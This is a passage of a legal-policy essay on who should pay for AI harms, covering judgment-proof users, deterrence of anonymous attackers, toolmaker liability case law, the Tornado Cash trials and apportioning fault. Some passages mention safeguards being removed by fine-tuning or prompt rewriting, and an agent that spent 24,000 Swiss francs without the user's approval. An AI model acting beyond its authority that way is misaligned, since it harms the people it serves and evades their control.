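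A shell company does not protect people from liability for their own carelessness. A manager who sets up an agent badly can still be sued personally, though the manager probably doesn't have $1 billion either. Courts can also pierce the corporate veil and make shareholders pay a company's debts, but American courts usually do this only when the owners have abused the company, for example by treating its money as their own.

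A legislature could go further and let victims sue the owners of any company that runs a risky AI system without enough assets or insurance. SB 1047 had a narrower provision for developers' affiliated companies. Owners of small companies that use AI would lose the protection that lets people start a business without risking their homes. The owners of the four-person pool company could lose everything they have, while the shareholders of a larger competitor would be safe because the competitor could pay its own debts. A rule limited to companies set up to avoid liability would spare the pool company, but victims would have to prove that the owners had set a company up for that purpose.

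### Making someone else cover the shortfall

The law could instead make the deployer or developer pay whatever the user cannot. Shavell finds that extending liability to a second party tends to improve care if that party can observe the first party's behavior, because it will then insist on precautions. A company that hosts a model can observe its users and insist on precautions. Making the publisher of an open-weight model liable may affect whether it publishes the model but will do little to change how people use it afterwards.

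If a deployer has to cover what the user with $200,000 cannot pay, the safeguard cuts the deployer's expected liability by nearly $900,000, so the deployer will install it or require the user to. But the poorer the user, the more the deployer has to cover. Even with the safeguard, the deployer's expected liability is about $100,000 for this user and zero for a user with $1 billion. The deployer therefore has a reason to charge poorer customers more, ask for proof of assets or turn them away. Making the deployer pay the whole loss, with no right to recover anything from the user, would remove its reason to prefer rich customers, but it would also remove the user's financial reason to be careful.

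The deployer must be able to pay too. A start-up selling legal advice may be nearly as judgment-proof as its customers. Liability then has to pass to the developer, and a large enough catastrophe could exceed even the developer's assets.

If the only aim is to compensate victims, a public fund could pay them when the user cannot, as some American states do for people injured by uninsured drivers. Shavell includes such funds among his remedies. A fund paid for by general taxes would cost small users very little, but it would give them no extra reason to take care.

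How much small users pay for prevention depends mainly on whether one safeguard can cover all users. If a developer can build the $50,000 safeguard into a model with a million users, making the developer liable for omitting it adds about five cents per user. If each account needs its own $50,000 safeguard, most small users will have to give up the system, whether the law makes them buy the safeguard or makes the deployer buy it and pass on the cost.

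## Intentional misuse and anonymous attackers

Buterin's argument for user liability applies best to people who use AI to commit crimes, because they choose to cause the harm. They are also the hardest users to collect damages from. A small business may have too little money to cover the damages, but it can at least be found. An attacker may be hiding in another country under a false name, and may have spent the proceeds before anyone works out what happened.

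### What a 1% chance of capture is worth

Suppose an attacker who has $20,000 earns another $100,000 from an attack that costs its victims $500,000. The authorities have a 1% chance of identifying and reaching the attacker. If they do, a court can take at most $120,000, so the expected penalty is at most $1,200, far less than the $100,000 gain.

More generally, an attacker who cares only about average gains and losses will go ahead if

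$$G > q\,[\min(W + G,\ D) + S].$$

Here *G* is the gain, *q* is the chance of capture, *W* is the attacker's other wealth and *D* is the damages a court awards. *S* is the amount the attacker would give up to avoid prison, which is zero if the only threat is a lawsuit.

Higher damages make no difference in this example, because *D* already exceeds everything the attacker has. On average, the victims recover at most $1,200 of their $500,000 loss. Financial liability alone would deter the attack only if the chance of capture were above 83%.

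Prison helps deter attackers because even one with no money has years of freedom to lose. In the table, each year in prison is assumed to be as bad for the attacker as losing $200,000.

| What the attacker loses if caught | Expected penalty at a 1% chance | Chance of capture needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $1,200 | 83% |
| $120,000 and 5 years | $11,200 | 9% |
| $120,000 and 20 years | $41,200 | 2.4% |

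With a 1% chance of capture, the sentence would have to be about 49 years before the attack stopped being worthwhile. This calculation probably overstates how much long sentences deter, since few people considering a crime care as much about the fortieth year in prison as about the first. Better detection is more promising, because a five-year sentence is enough if investigators catch one attacker in eleven.

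Repeating the crime raises both the risk of capture and the proceeds. Someone who carries out 50 such attacks has about a 40% chance of being caught at some point, and could collect $5 million in total.

### Which attackers respond to a penalty

The formula describes profit-seeking criminals fairly well, because they can compare one crime with another and will give up an attack that becomes too risky or too expensive.

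State-backed groups are different because identifying them may achieve very little. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York notes in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that the FBI publicly attributed the Ronin hack, a large cryptocurrency theft, to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean organisation under American sanctions. The US Treasury put the amount Lazarus stole and laundered at $600 million. Investigators identified the group, but no American court can expect North Korea to hand over its hackers or pay damages for them. Sanctions can still make the money harder to spend by threatening anyone who deals with the group, which moves the legal pressure onto intermediaries.

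The threat of punishment doesn't deter some people. Ten more years in prison won't change the mind of someone who expects to die in an attack or wants to kill a great many people for its own sake, and neither will a damages award. Laws can help only if they stop such people before they succeed.

Users of self-hosted open-weight models may have any of these motives, but they are harder to trace. A company that rents out a model has the user's account details, payment records and perhaps a log of every request, all of which the police can ask for. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no such records with anyone, so investigators have to start from the victim's computers or trace payments. A careful criminal will therefore prefer a self-hosted model if it is good enough for the job, and companies' records will mostly cover honest customers and careless criminals.

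### Whether developer liability fills the gap

Developers are easy to find and usually have money, so they respond to penalties. If criminals used a hosted model for 200 attacks a year, each costing the victims $500,000, a $5 million monitoring system that stopped half of them would prevent $50 million of harm a year. But if only users are liable, nobody has a legal reason to buy the system. The attackers do not want it, honest customers do not bear the losses from the attacks, and the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

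The benefit shrinks if blocked attackers switch to another model. If 80 of the 100 blocked attacks succeed with a different model, the system prevents $10 million of harm and is still worth its price, but it is no longer worth it if more than 90 succeed. Developer liability therefore does the most good when a model is much more useful to criminals than anything they could download for free.

A victim who sues the developer for negligence must also show that the developer's carelessness was a proximate cause of the loss, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The developer will answer that the criminal's own decision broke the chain of causation. That defence can succeed, but it generally fails if the developer should have foreseen the crime, especially if the danger of that crime was the reason the developer had to take care. For example, a company that stores explosives behind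 a broken lock can't expect to escape liability by blaming the thief.

This exception helps victims most with crimes that developers already test for, such as hacking, and less with a fraud that nobody had imagined. Making developers liable for the crimes of anonymous attackers gives victims a defendant who can pay, but a victim still has to show that the attacker used this developer's model and that it made a difference. If nobody finds the attacker, there may be no way to tell which model they used, or whether they used one at all.

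### Where American law draws the line for toolmakers

Victims sometimes accuse a toolmaker of aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted aiding and abetting narrowly in several recent cases about companies that sell to the general public.

An older case shows when a supplier can be criminally liable for a customer's misuse of its product. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute narcotics illegally. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy was selling this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned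 it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Victims of an attack by the terrorist group ISIS sued several social media companies, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove its accounts. The Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and found that the companies had not done this, since they had treated ISIS's supporters like their billions of other users. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* describes the Court's worry that ordinary merchants might otherwise be liable for any misuse of what they sold.

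Two years later, the Court threw out Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gun manufacturers for supplying dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She accepted that some dealers broke the law, that the manufacturers knew this, and that they could have done more to find those dealers and cut off their supply. This was not enough to make the manufacturers liable, because they sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law.

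Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had failed to make serial numbers impossible for criminals to remove. Kagan replied that this failure did not make the manufacturers accomplices. A developer of an open-weight model could make the same argument about safeguards that a criminal removes after downloading the weights.

In March 2026 the Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, an internet provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. Morrison Foerster stresses in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* that the copyright owner has to prove intent.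 Under all these decisions, a company that sells a general-purpose model to everyone on the same terms is probably safe from liability, but a company that builds a model for fraudsters and advertises it to them is not.

American law sometimes makes toolmakers pay for their customers' crimes. Mexico had to argue that the gun makers were accomplices because a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most other claims over the criminal misuse of guns, including claims based on carelessness alone. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and cause the harm by doing so. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the Court did not need to decide whether the manufacturers proximately caused Mexico's losses.

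Congress passed the shield to stop a wave of lawsuits against gun makers, which suggests that courts could not be relied on to dismiss them all. AI developers have no comparable protection, so a victim can still sue them for negligence, which is far easier to prove than a desire for the crime to succeed. The gun cases therefore support developers on aiding and abetting but offer very little guidance on negligence.

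Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Congress wanted legislatures, rather than lawsuits, to decide what duties gun makers owe. Buterin prefers the opposite for AI, partly because liability avoids detailed regulation. If Congress gave AI developers a similar shield and passed no safety rules, neither lawsuits nor regulation would give them much reason to prevent crime.

### When a developer knows too much

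Criminal law also requires more than knowledge. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts the cases of Backpage, a website for classified advertisements, and FedEx. Backpage's staff edited advertisements for prostitution to make them look lawful and taught advertisers how to get past its own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted others. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it served them as it served everybody else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. (UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.)

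*Artificial Guilt?* infers that it matters how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. Applied to AI, these factors would protect a developer whose model answers a burglar's question about locks as it would answer a locksmith's, but not one whose staff helped a known fraudster rewrite prompts until the safeguards failed.

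These rules can discourage developers from monitoring their users. A developer that watches its accounts may find out who is planning a crime, and if it keeps serving that customer, it moves a little closer to the position of the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*. A developer that has published its weights can't end up in that position, because it can't know who is using them to plan a crime. The law does treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts much like someone who knows them, but publishing weights has many purposes besides avoiding knowledge. Accomplice liability works rather like Buterin's "tax" on control, and has the same drawback of rewarding developers who give up control.

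Prosecutors might instead charge a developer with recklessness, which does not require wanting to help a criminal. Warnings would then matter a great deal. In *People v. Knoller*, a Californian walked two aggressive dogs through her apartment building without muzzles, despite about 30 earlier incidents, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, though the courts later disagreed about the standard. But when Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, the jury acquitted the company. Neither case involved someone else who chose to do the harm, so a charge against an AI developer would be even harder to prove.

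### The Tornado Cash prosecutions

Decentralists also warn about the consequences of holding developers responsible for other people's crimes. *Navigating Developer Liability in Open-Source Code* (Wong, 2024), presented at the Ethereum community's conference, Devcon, cites the Tornado Cash case as evidence that developers can be liable for how people use open-source code.

Roman Storm and two co-founders developed Tornado Cash in 2019. Anyone can normally follow a payment on Ethereum from one address to the next. Tornado Cash let people put money into a shared pool from one address and later withdraw it to another, which made the two addresses hard to connect. The pool ran on programs that nobody could change once they were on the blockchain, and the founders never held the users' money.

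The US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. A federal appeals court ruled in late 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because the sanctions extended to software that ran by itself. The criminal case against Storm continued, and he went on trial in New York in the summer of 2025.

Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that both sides agreed that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using the service, and that at least some customers were honest. Prosecutors argued that he kept running and promoting the service anyway, made money from it and chose not to add strong safeguards. His lawyers compared the service to a hammer or an encrypted messaging app, and said he had tried to block users in certain places.

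On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. He was still awaiting sentencing in January 2026, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin condemns criminalization of code in appeal for Tornado Cash developer* (2026).

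A Dutch court had been harsher on his co-founder Alexey Pertsev, convicting him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentencing him to 64 months in prison. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* quotes the court's finding that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that people were depositing the proceeds of crime. Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough for liability under *Taamneh*, but it may be under the Dutch test. Anyone who publishes a powerful open-weight model has arguably accepted a similar chance that criminals will use it.

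Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 and is appealing. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports that the appeal court had set no hearing date when his lawyer, Judith de Boer, spoke at Dutch Blockchain Week 2026. De Boer asked whether someone who cannot change a program should be responsible forever for what others do with it. Publishers of open-weight models could ask the same question.

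The parallel with AI is good on that point and weaker on others. Prosecutors said that Storm and his partners paid for the infrastructure that kept the service going, advertised its anonymity and took out more than $12 million in profits. He also carried on after the FBI had named the group behind the Ronin hack. A company that publishes model weights and does nothing further has a better defence than Storm did. His conviction also rests on the law of money transmission, which has no counterpart for language models.

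But the trial supports Buterin's fear that liability turns toolmakers into gatekeepers. Prosecutors blamed Storm for letting criminals use his tool, and his lawyers defended him partly by showing that he had tried to block some users. Mayer Brown suggests that the jury may have expected developers to find a way to oversee what they create. That is a guess, and the jury deadlocked on two charges, but a cautious developer would probably draw the same conclusion.

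American policy has since become more lenient towards the developers, though not consistently. In an April 2025 memo, the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop charging regulatory violations such as unlicensed money transmitting in digital asset cases. Storm's trial still went ahead, and that November a founder of Samourai Wallet, another service that mixed users' money, received a five-year sentence.

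U.S. Congress' *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (2026) would clarify how money transmission law treats "non-controlling" developers, a distinction close to Buterin's. The July version of the larger Clarity Act also included protections for software developers, according to The Block's *Senate releases latest version of Clarity Act including software developer protections* (2026). A month later the bill was stuck in the Senate, and Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* gave it only a limited chance of passing in September.

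### Finding attackers without watching everyone

Buterin gave about $170,000 to Storm's defence and wrote a letter supporting him in January 2026. He has used Storm's software himself to buy technical tools and give to human rights charities without leaving a record in a corporate or government database. These are good reasons to want privacy. But user liability deters attackers only if someone can find them, and software of this kind makes thieves as well as donors harder to find.

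He faces the same dilemma with AI. A five-year sentence deters an attacker if the chance of capture is 9%. To raise that chance from 1% to 9%, companies that host models might have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of what those customers ask. For self-hosted models, someone would have to register every download or watch what people run on their own computers. User liability was supposed to avoid this kind of centralised control. *d/acc* describes an extreme version, a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret.

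If a service identifies all its users, nearly all the people it identifies will be innocent. If 100 of its million users are attackers, it has to identify 9,999 innocent people for each attacker. The attackers have the strongest reason to use a stolen identity or move to an open-weight model, so the service may still not identify many of them.

A decentralist could accept this and punish only the attackers whom the police catch by ordinary means. Investigators would start from a crime and a suspect and get a warrant if they needed private records, and nobody else would have to identify themselves. Better-trained cybercrime units would raise the chance of capture somewhat without general monitoring of AI users. This is a reasonable position for theft and fraud, especially if a public fund compensates victims. It works poorly against someone who wants to release a pathogen, because catching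 that person afterwards does not save the victims.

That suggests a compromise in which only the most dangerous capabilities require identification. A model could answer most questions for anyone, but give detailed help with certain kinds of biology or hacking only to people who had identified themselves. If 1% of the million users wanted such help, the service would check 10,000 people instead of everyone.

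Cryptography could reduce the intrusion further. Buterin is enthusiastic about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A biologist could prove that they hold a licence without giving their name. This works well for screening but not for liability, because a victim needs to know who to sue. The system would need some way to reveal the name after a crime, and whoever controlled that would hold the kind of power Buterin distrusts.

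Somebody also has to decide which capabilities are dangerous. This is hard for hacking, where defenders need much the same help as attackers, and many defenders are volunteers with no employer to vouch for them. The restriction also has little effect once an open-weight model can do the same things. Still, a decentralist can accept identification for a short list of capabilities much more easily than identification for every chatbot user, provided that the list stays short.

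Buterin's own programme offers the third way out, which is to make attacks fail. An attack that costs $8,000 and has a one-in-five chance of paying $100,000 brings in $20,000 on average, so it is worth trying. If better security cuts the chance to one in twenty, the attack brings in only $5,000 on average, and a profit-seeking criminal gives up even with no risk of being caught. State-backed groups and people who don't fear punishment may keep trying, but they succeed less often. In the pandemic that Buterin imagines for 2042, air filters, pocket virus detectors and masks stop the disease within two months, without anyone having to find out where the virus came from.

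Liability can support defence by falling on people who are easy to find. Buterin suggests holding owners or operators liable for any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to do something catastrophic. Hospitals and data centres can't disappear as attackers can, so the threat of liability would give them a reason to secure their machines in advance, without anyone having to identify the AI's users.

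As he words it, though, the rule would cover a household whose internet router an AI had hijacked. The household is itself a victim of the crime, could not pay for a catastrophe, and probably doesn't know how to secure a router. If the flaw is in the router's software, the manufacturer could fix a million routers with one update, which makes it the least-cost avoider. The proposal makes more sense for careless businesses, such as those that ignored a repair that had been available for months. Such a business could not blame the hacker, just as the company with the broken lock could not blame the thief.

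## Harms with many contributing causes

A victim can lose in court even when every defendant is rich and easy to find, because the victim still has to prove whose conduct caused the loss. Several companies and a user have usually shaped what an AI system does. Some harms are also spread across so many people that none has much reason to sue.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in the United States must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct wrongful. Steenson (2023) explains that the third *Restatement of Torts*, adopted in 2010, uses the but-for test for the first requirement and calls the second "scope of liability" instead of "proximate cause". According to H2O, a collection of free legal casebooks, the old term confuses people because a "proximate" cause is often not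 the nearest one in space or time.

Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it helps hackers, and the model then gives a patient dangerous advice about a drug. The tests would have delayed the release by a month, and the patient would have had no model to ask, so skipping them was a but-for cause of the harm. A claim based on the missing tests still fails, because the harm must come from the risk that made skipping them careless, and that risk was hacking. H2O's *Scope of the Risk* quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's explanation in *Paroline v. United States* (2014) that this requirement excludes harms better described as "mere fortuity".

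### A model, a fine-tune, an application and a prompt

The but-for test applies to the careless part of what each party did, so to win against the developer, the neighbour must show that a more careful developer would have prevented the accident. Showing that the pool company's assistant, and therefore the toxic gas, depended on the base model is not enough, because both also depended on the electricity supply. The neighbour could argue that the developer should have warned that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but the pool company might have ignored the warning.

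The pool company's own part is easy to prove, because the original model refused to run both pumps and the fine-tuned one did not. Often a change only alters the odds. Suppose a base model makes a certain dangerous mistake in 3 of every 10,000 requests, and careless fine-tuning raises the rate to 5. Of every five accidents, three would have happened anyway. If *r₀* is the rate before the change and *r₁* the rate after it, the chance that the change caused a particular accident is

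$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1},$$

which here is 40%. Civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so every victim loses, although the fine-tuner caused two accidents in five. If the fine-tuning had raised the rate to 7, the chance would be 57%. Every victim could then win, and the fine-tuner would pay for seven accidents after causing four. On statistical evidence alone, the fine-tuner pays for everything if it more than doubles the risk and for nothing if it does not.

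Overlapping faults cause a different problem. Suppose one company's fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, and another company's application instructs the model never to refuse a customer. If either change alone would have caused the accident, each company can truthfully say that the accident would have happened without its change. Courts usually reject this excuse, but the victim has to show that each change would have been enough on its own.

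Researchers have begun to build a technical version of the but-for test. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) presents a method for estimating how a model would have behaved without one stage of its training, without having to retrain it. The method identified stages that had caused models to learn misleading patterns in image classification and toxic text detection. It could help a court separate a base model's contribution from a fine-tuner's. But it estimates the effect of removing a whole stage, whereas a court wants to know how the model would have behaved if that stage had been done carefully. It also does not cover the application or the prompt.

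Agents also make the scope of liability harder to settle. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a man had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the case to show how an agent can take a harmful action that the user did not choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise argues that many users may not be liable for negligence, because they may not be able to foresee an agent's choices.

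A court can get around this by describing the risk more broadly. Yao accepts that a broader description may establish that somebody had a duty to take care, but points out that it does not settle how to divide the fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose drawing a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another. In their example, a user asks for a market report, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A graph would show the court who gave each system its goal and safeguards, though judges would still have to decide how much each connection mattered.

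### Losses spread thinly over many people

If a faulty pricing system overcharges 10 million customers by $3 each, they lose $30 million in total, but no customer would hire a lawyer to recover $3. A class action can combine their claims if the same evidence proves all of them. Class actions help less when nobody can tell who the victims are. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot raises the number of cases of an illness from 1,000 to 1,100. Each patient has about a 9% chance of being one of the extra hundred, so all 1,100 would lose under the but-for test.

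Companies seem to expect harms of this sort to cost them little. *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had reported to American investors. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to things like the information people receive, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The paper argues that this is because these harms fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account. One of its examples fits this explanation imperfectly. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a loss the outlets could measure, though their readers would find it much harder to prove what they lost.

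Compensation appears to be rare for AI incidents in general. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found it in only 65 of the incidents it examined, about 6%, and AI companies paid in 53 of those 65. Private settlements could make the true figure higher, and some of the other incidents may have caused no loss that a court would compensate.

### Dividing a $1 billion loss

Suppose the victims of a $1 billion accident prove causation, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a user who has no money, 10% to the deployer, 30% to the developer and none to the victims. Under several liability, the victims collect $100 million from the deployer and $300 million from the developer, and bear the other $600 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $1 billion if the deployer and developer can pay it between them.

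The companies must then decide who covers the user's $600 million. In the barge case, the defendant who had paid the victim had to bear any shortfall. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, modern American courts and statutes more often divide the shortfall in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, two solvent parties' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. Here the developer would take three-quarters of the shortfall and the deployer one-quarter.

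| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300 million | $100 million | $600 million |
| Joint and several, developer covers the shortfall | $900 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Joint and several, shortfall divided by fault | $750 million | $250 million | $0 |
| Joint and several only for a party with at least 51% of the fault | $300 million | $100 million | $600 million |

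Several liability can give companies too little reason to take care. Suppose the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and the developer was at fault for omitting a $500,000 safeguard that would have cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would have prevented $900,000 of expected harm. Under several liability, omitting it costs the developer only $300,000 on average, so a self-interested developer leaves it out. If the developer also has to cover three-quarters of the user's share, omitting the safeguard costs $750,000 on average, so the developer buys it.

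Joint and several liability makes jury mistakes more expensive, however. If a jury wrongly assigns 1% of the fault to a careful deployer, that deployer owes $10 million under several liability and possibly the whole $1 billion under joint and several liability. In response, it may buy precautions that aren't worth their cost or leave the market.

a16z wants courts to use several liability for this reason. It argues that start-ups are the least able to survive a huge judgment for a harm they only partly caused. In the $1 billion example the choice of rule makes no difference to a start-up deployer with $3 million, because $100 million would bankrupt it as surely as $250 million. The objection matters more for medium-sized losses. If the loss were $10 million, the start-up would owe $1 million under several liability and survive. Under joint and several liability it would owe $2.5 million if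 the developer paid its part, but all $10 million if the developer were beyond the court's reach.

Those are serious costs for a small company. But under several liability the victims of the $10 million accident bear $6 million of the loss, and they may be small businesses too. A legislature could protect minor contributors by applying the joint rule only above some share of fault. A 20% threshold would exempt the deployer from the joint rule here and still let the victims collect everything from the developer, whereas the 51% threshold in the table exempts both companies. Legislatures can also make exceptions for particular dangers, as Nevada and Oregon do. Both states generally use several liability for negligence but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution.

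### How mock jurors moved the blame

Percentages of fault come from jurors, who may want to assign some of it to the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested what happens to that blame when the law does not allow this. In the experiment, 199 Americans recruited through the research site Prolific each judged two of four imaginary accidents, every one causing a $100,000 loss:

- A fan used AI and other software to imitate a woman's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
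- A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's advice to fast alongside a diet plan written by AI.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted a neighbouring shop's records from a server they shared.

Participants first learned a simplified version of the legal tests for fault. In phase one they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. In phase two they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In phase three they learned how the law turns percentages into money, and revised their answers using a calculator that showed the effect.

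About 36% of the participants who passed the relevant attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. Across all cases, this produced 97 verdicts with some blame for the AI. One participant's figures show how the blame could move:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company absorbed the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
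| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The participant's actual phase two verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If liability is several and the user cannot pay, the victim would collect only $30,000 under the actual verdict, compared with $55,000 if the company took on the AI's share.

The study calls this movement "blame leakage". If the baseline is that the company absorbs everything, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17, so the user's share rose in about half of all the verdicts. If the baseline is proportional growth, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%, and the user received some of it in 16. These figures don't measure how much blame moved.

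The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should take on the AI's share of the blame. That is debatable, especially in the kidnapping and diet cases, where the descriptions gave the company no causal role in the harm. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame towards people, since it already accounts for everyone else's share growing when the AI is removed. But the experiment had no comparison group that answered again with the AI still on the list, so some of the change may have come from second thoughts.

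Phase three tested whether jurors adjust their verdicts to get a particular financial result. A "liability cliff" is a point where a tiny change in fault causes a large change in who pays. The table uses the study's $100,000 loss. Its last two rows assume a faultless victim and a user with no money.

| Rule | Just before the cliff | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Victim with 0% of the fault collects $100,000 | Victim with 1% collects nothing |
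| Modified comparative negligence | Victim with 49% collects $51,000 | Victim with 50% collects nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Company with 0% pays nothing | Company with 1% can owe $100,000 |
| The same, with a 51% threshold | Company with 50% pays $50,000 | Company with 51% can owe $100,000 |

Real courts also apply thresholds at which a small change in a defendant's share of fault can greatly change how much it owes. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

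Few mock jurors moved their verdicts across a cliff. Participants who learned about one did so in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about rules without cliffs. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they moved verdicts towards the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who crossed a cliff rarely admitted that money had mattered. One cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that it had promised to keep manuscripts safe, which the description did not mention.

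The study concludes that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence is encouraging but limited. For the rule with the 51% threshold, the data are compatible with a shift of almost 15 points. Participants also saw their earlier answers before revising them, which probably encouraged consistency. Joint liability also does not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, because the law deducts the victim's share first.

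The participants differed from a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and long experience of online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Each person read short descriptions alone, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and did not deliberate. In each case, one company was both developer and deployer, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide blame between a model's maker and the business that adapted it.

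### What to do when nobody can prove the cause

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* recommends presuming a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The EU's product rules already contain milder presumptions. Presumptions help most when the company has the relevant files, because it can then rebut a mistaken one. If nobody can know what caused the accident, a presumption changes which side loses the case but doesn't make the ruling more accurate.

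Yao would require whoever controls an agent's records to keep tamper-evident logs of its instructions, actions and approvals. If the logs were missing or selective, the court could assume that the missing records would have counted against that party, or require it to prove it was not at fault. In the Davos case, logs would show whether the man had approved the sponsorship or given the agent general authority to spend, but not what a better-designed agent would have done.

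Rerunning the agent could help show whether a missing safeguard caused the accident. Experts could restore the agent to the moment before the accident, add the safeguard and see how often the agent still did harm. If it did harm in 80 of 100 runs without the safeguard and 20 of 100 with it, the safeguard would probably have prevented the accident. Few physical accidents allow such an experiment. Open weights make it easier because the victim's expert can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model may have retired it before the trial.

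**Market-share liability.** In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims by women who alleged that they had cancer and other illnesses because their mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later the women could not identify whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. In a later case, the court decided that each maker owed only its own share (several liability), so a victim would bear the shares of any makers missing from the lawsuit.

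Richardson dissented in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objecting that the companies were no more able to disprove causation than the women were to prove it. A defender of market-share liability can reply that errors should roughly cancel out over thousands of cases, so a company with 40% of the market pays for about 40% of the harm.

Dividing liability by market share works for identical pills but not for AI models with different safeguards. Suppose a fraudster's messages could have come from any of five chatbots. A developer with 40% of the market would pay 40% of the loss even if its model refuses nearly all such requests. Under strict liability, the developer would also have too little reason to improve its safeguards, because a $5 million safeguard that prevented $10 million of fraud would reduce its liability by only $4 million. Courts would also struggle to measure the market share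 of an open-weight model.

**Superfund-style burden shifting.** *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests Superfund, the American law for cleaning up toxic waste sites, as a model for AI supply chains. Each contributor would be liable for a share and responsible for disproving its part. This suits large companies that have test results and records of what they changed. It would be much harder on a volunteer who publishes a small fine-tune that ends up in a product, because the volunteer may be unable to afford an expert to show that the change was harmless. A decentralist should therefore want an exemption for minor, non-commercial contributors.

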